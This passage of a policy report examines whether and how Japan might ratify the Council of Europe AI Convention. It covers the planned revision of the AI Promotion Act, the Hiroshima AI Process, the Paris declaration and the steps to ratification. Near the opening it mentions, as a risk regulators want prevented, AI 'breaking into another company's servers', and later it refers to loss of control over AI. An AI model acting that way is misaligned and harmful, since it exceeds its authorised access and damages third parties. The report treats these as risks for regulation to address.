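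Providers would have to make their models refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about how to make biological weapons. They would also have to prevent unexpected behaviour, such as AI breaking into another company's servers, and report serious incidents. If the government found a company's precautions inadequate, it would first recommend improvements, then order them, and finally penalise the company if it still refused.

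The working group's draft called these penalties "indirect". A company would face a penalty for disobeying an order or failing to provide required reports, not directly for weak safety measures (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る*, 2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) lists maximum penalties of 100 million yen for businesses and a year in prison for individuals. Neither the Kyodo nor the Jiji report includes these figures, so they are best treated as unconfirmed.

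Companies disagreed about how strict the rules should be. At the working group's second meeting, Anthropic's Japanese branch said that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported mandatory incident reports and risk reports every six months. Google opposed duties that apply before a product's release and wanted incident reports limited to cases such as serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the same rules to work for foreign companies, so that domestic firms would not carry most of the burden.

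The revision would help Japan meet some of the Convention's requirements for companies. Cyberattacks can threaten people's lives and privacy, so binding duties to prevent them would count as measures against risks to human rights. The power to demand reports would also partly fix the weakness in Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. If Japan chose the Convention's "other appropriate measures" option for companies, it could cite these binding duties rather than only voluntary guidelines.

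The working group's proposal would do very little for the woman whose claim the city refused. The city uses AI but does not provide it, and the working group considered excluding specialised services that pose little severe risk, which could include screening software. The published outline would not give her notice, records or a way to complain. The working group also rejected a general law on all AI risks and left the rest to existing laws and guidelines. It proposed a larger role for the AI Safety Institute, which could give an oversight body technical support, but did not suggest that the institute supervise public authorities or hear complaints.

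## Who would carry the treaty forward, and what ratification takes

The foreign ministry, the Cabinet and the Diet handle treaties in Japan. The AI Promotion Act contains general duties on international cooperation and creates a body to coordinate AI policy, but it does not make anyone responsible for ratifying the Convention.

### International cooperation in the AI Promotion Act

Under Article 3(5), one of the Act's basic principles, AI research and use should advance through international cooperation, in which Japan should "endeavor to play a leading role". Article 17 is more definite, and under it the "national government" is to promote cooperation and "actively participate in formulating international norms" (official English version, Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025).

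"National government" in Article 17 translates *kuni*, the State, which Japanese statutes often use in contrast to local governments. Article 18, on the AI Basic Plan, uses *seifu*, a narrower term for the executive. In practice, ministries would carry out both duties. Neither article assigns its duty to the AI Strategy Headquarters itself, whose own tasks come later in the Act.

Article 17 of the Act describes helping to write norms, which Japan was already doing when it negotiated the Convention, before the Act existed. Nothing in the article obliges Japan to join the Convention it helped write. A government could cite Article 17 as easily in support of voluntary rules as in support of ratification.

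Even without ratification, the Convention could influence the Article 13 guidelines, which must reflect international norms. It could also affect future reviews of the Act, because a supplementary provision requires the government to take international trends into account.

### The Headquarters and the foreign ministry

Articles 19 to 28 set up the AI Strategy Headquarters under the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. Its tasks are to draft the AI Basic Plan and promote its implementation, and to propose and coordinate other important AI measures. The Cabinet Office handles its administrative work. None of these articles mentions treaties.

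Its most useful power for ratification is probably in Article 25, which lets it ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for documents and explanations. The Convention would apply to every town hall in Japan, so someone would need to find out which AI systems each one uses and what records it keeps. The Act has no penalty for refusing such a request.

The foreign ministry is responsible under its founding law for concluding and interpreting treaties. Its European Policy Division prepared the April 2025 summary of the Convention. The division can explain the treaty, but it does not run welfare offices or supervise the police, so it could not carry out most of the treaty's duties.

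Ratification would therefore require the foreign ministry to prepare the treaty and the other ministries to agree on how to comply. The Headquarters is the obvious place to reach that agreement, because its members include the foreign minister and the communications minister, whose ministry supplied Japan's negotiator. Its mandate to coordinate AI policy is broad enough to include this work, but it would have to choose to take it up.

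### The AI Basic Plan

The AI Basic Plan is the main document in which the government could announce such a choice. The Headquarters prepares a draft, and the prime minister asks the Cabinet to adopt it. The Cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025, and the government published a draft revision about six months later. According to *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a June 2026 wire report republished by Japan Herald, the revision called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers on risks such as misuse. It highlighted cyberattacks and also covered disinformation.

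The Headquarters approved the draft of the second plan on 10 July. In her remarks at that meeting, published in *人工知能戦略本部* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen the Japan AI Safety Institute, and told a minister, Onoda, to arrange for Japan to host an AI summit soon. Neither her remarks nor the June report mentioned the Convention. Both accounts are short, so the plan itself could still refer to the treaty.

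In October the government added another coordinating body, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, led by Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara. According to *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked another minister, Furukawa, to advance the review of the AI law. He left "strengthening AI governance" until after the new year, when the results would be used to revise the relevant plans. The revised plans could include the Convention if a minister asks for it.

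### What Japan would owe the other Parties

Article 17 of the AI Promotion Act leaves Japan to decide which international talks to join and what to contribute, while the Convention is more specific about its Parties' obligations to one another.

Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, with representatives from every Party. The Conference discusses problems in applying the treaty, considers amendments, makes recommendations on interpretation and helps to settle disputes. It can also hold public hearings. A Party from outside the Council of Europe must help fund the Conference and agrees the amount with the Committee of Ministers.

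Under Article 24, each Party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public authorities and private actors. If Japan chose "other appropriate measures" for companies, it would have to describe those measures to the other Parties. The Conference decides the format of the reports and how to handle them.

Article 25 requires Parties to cooperate and, as appropriate, to exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This includes risks that emerge in research or the private sector. The treaty also encourages Parties to help other states join. Japan could do much of this under its existing powers, but inquiries under Article 16 of its own Act are voluntary, which would limit what it could learn from an uncooperative company.

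A practical reason for Japan to join early is that the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. As a Party, Japan could block rules it found unworkable. If it joined later, it would probably have to accept reporting arrangements that others had designed.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan has put much more diplomatic effort into a voluntary alternative, the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched in May 2023 as chair of the G7. That October, the G7 issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December it added a wider set of principles for everyone involved in AI, including users.

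The code lists eleven actions developers should take, including testing their systems for risks before and after release, protecting them from theft and attack, publishing their capabilities and limits, and helping people identify AI-generated content. In May 2024 Japan started a Friends Group for countries outside the G7 that support the process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Google, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

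| | The Convention | The Hiroshima AI Process |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | States and the EU | Mainly organisations that develop advanced AI |
| Legal force | Binds each Party | Voluntary |
| Main concern | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI affects them | Safe and trustworthy development of advanced AI |
| Follow-up | National oversight and reports to the Conference of the Parties | Companies' published answers to the OECD questionnaire |
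| People who suffer harm | Access to records, complaints and remedies | No complaints procedure |

The voluntary process has the advantage of directly addressing the companies that build the most powerful models, wherever they are based. The G7 can also update it without asking any parliament to approve a treaty, and a company that answers the questionnaire may disclose more about its testing than a government would in a report to Strasbourg.

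The Hiroshima process does very little about governments' own use of AI. If a city used AI to refuse someone's benefit claim, for example, that person could not use the process's code of conduct to challenge the decision. Japan could follow the code fully without doing most of what the Convention requires of public authorities. The two instruments overlap on risk management and transparency, but Japan still has to decide whether it wants binding duties for its public sector as well as voluntary ones for developers.

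G7 governments are still focusing on advanced AI. Their digital ministers discussed AI security and the protection of young people online on 20 October 2026. The chair's statement on AI security raised the option of a high-level expert group, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

### Did Japan sign the Paris declaration?

Takaichi made a similar case for cooperation on 9 November 2026, when she spoke online at a meeting on AI security hosted by France. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that she discussed cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, called international cooperation essential and repeated her plan to host a summit. The report does not mention whether she signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the declaration issued that day.

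Published lists of the Paris declaration's signatories conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same six. Ziegler (2026) reported on 11 November, in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, that Takaichi had not signed. However, the Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

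Japan most likely joined shortly after the first list came out. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. The Dutch text includes a reference to "verification" that is missing from the Canadian text but appears in the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which suggests that the Dutch page is more up to date. However, the Dutch page dates every signature to 9 November and omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company on the Canadian list. Neither government explains the difference, so the report that Japan refused to sign is doubtful but not disproved.

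The declaration is a political statement and has no effect on Japan's position under the Convention. Its signatories promise to develop common ways to evaluate advanced models, clarify who is responsible for harm and share information about serious incidents. The declaration builds explicitly on the Hiroshima process and does not mention the Convention.

### From signature to ratification

To turn its 2025 signature into a binding commitment, Japan would normally go through these steps:

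1. *Domestic review.* The foreign ministry and the other ministries compare each article with Japanese law and decide whether they need new legislation. They would also choose an option for private companies and an oversight mechanism. The foreign ministry prepares an official Japanese translation, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's in-house legal adviser, checks the treaty and any related bills.
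2. *Submission to the Diet.* Article 73 of the constitution gives the Cabinet the power to conclude treaties but requires the Diet's approval, normally in advance.
3. *Diet approval.* Both houses vote. If they disagree and cannot settle the matter in a joint committee, or if the upper house does not act within 30 days, the lower house's decision stands (Articles 60 and 61).
4. *Deposit.* The government sends a formal document consenting to the treaty to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, together with its declaration on private companies.
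5. *Entry into force.* The Cabinet publishes the treaty in Japan, and its duties begin after the waiting period of at least three months.

Under a rule that Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira set out in 1974, the government seeks the Diet's approval only for international agreements that require legislation, create new spending obligations or have major political importance. The first category includes agreements that oblige Japan to keep existing laws in place. The Convention would almost certainly need approval on this ground, since many of its articles require Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures.

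In an April 2025 summary, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still marked the treaty's Japanese title as provisional, which suggests that the official translation was unfinished. The summary included no timetable for ratification.

### Eleven years for the Cybercrime Convention

The process can take more than a decade, as it did when Japan joined another Council of Europe treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime. Japan signed that convention in Budapest on 23 November 2001, the day it opened for signature, and the Diet approved it in April 2004. But Japan did not deposit its consent until 3 July 2012, and the convention took effect for Japan that November.

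The delay came mainly from the laws needed to implement the treaty. Japan usually makes sure its domestic law complies before it consents to be bound, and here it needed a new offence of creating computer viruses and new rules on preserving electronic evidence. In 2004 the government put these changes in the same bill as a much more controversial proposal to punish criminal conspiracy, which it wanted for a separate UN treaty on organised crime. Opponents feared the conspiracy offence would threaten civil liberties. The bill lapsed when the prime minister dissolved the lower house in 2005, and a second version lapsed in 2009. In 2011 the government introduced the cybercrime provisions without the conspiracy offence, and the Diet passed them within months.

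Japan might ratify the AI Convention faster because it does not require new criminal offences and can be implemented through guidelines as well as laws. If the government decided that existing measures were enough, it could send the treaty to the Diet without an implementing bill. But if it wanted to give public bodies new duties on records and risk assessment, it would have to decide which bill to put them in. Adding them to the planned revision of the AI Promotion Act would save time only if the Diet passed the whole bill quickly. A dispute over the rules for AI developers could delay the duties on public bodies such as welfare offices, much as the conspiracy offence delayed the cybercrime law.

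Japan deliberately moved more slowly on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It signed in 2007, but disability groups urged the government to reform domestic law before ratifying. The Diet then strengthened the basic law on disability and passed a law against disability discrimination, and Japan ratified in January 2014. People who want better protection from AI could also argue for reform before ratification, since the government has more reason to change the law while ratification depends on it.

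### Where the treaty stands

The Convention has not yet entered into force. Some websites say it did so in 2025, but nobody had ratified it by then. The EU was the first to ratify it, in May 2026, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe announced. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the Convention in October, and in late November it had 21 signatures and two ratifications.

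The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. It still needs three more, at least two of them from member states. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five, because the EU is not itself a member. None of the EU's 27 countries appears separately among the signatories in the Dutch government's treaty database. That leaves 14 member states that have signed but not ratified, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Japan's ratification would also count towards the five, but the treaty could not enter into force without at least two of these states.

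If three suitable ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027. Japan could hardly be among them, given the steps still ahead. It would be more realistic, though still ambitious, for the Diet to approve the treaty in its regular session in the first half of 2027. If the government then deposited its consent in June, Japan's duties would begin on 1 October 2027, provided enough other states had ratified by the end of June.
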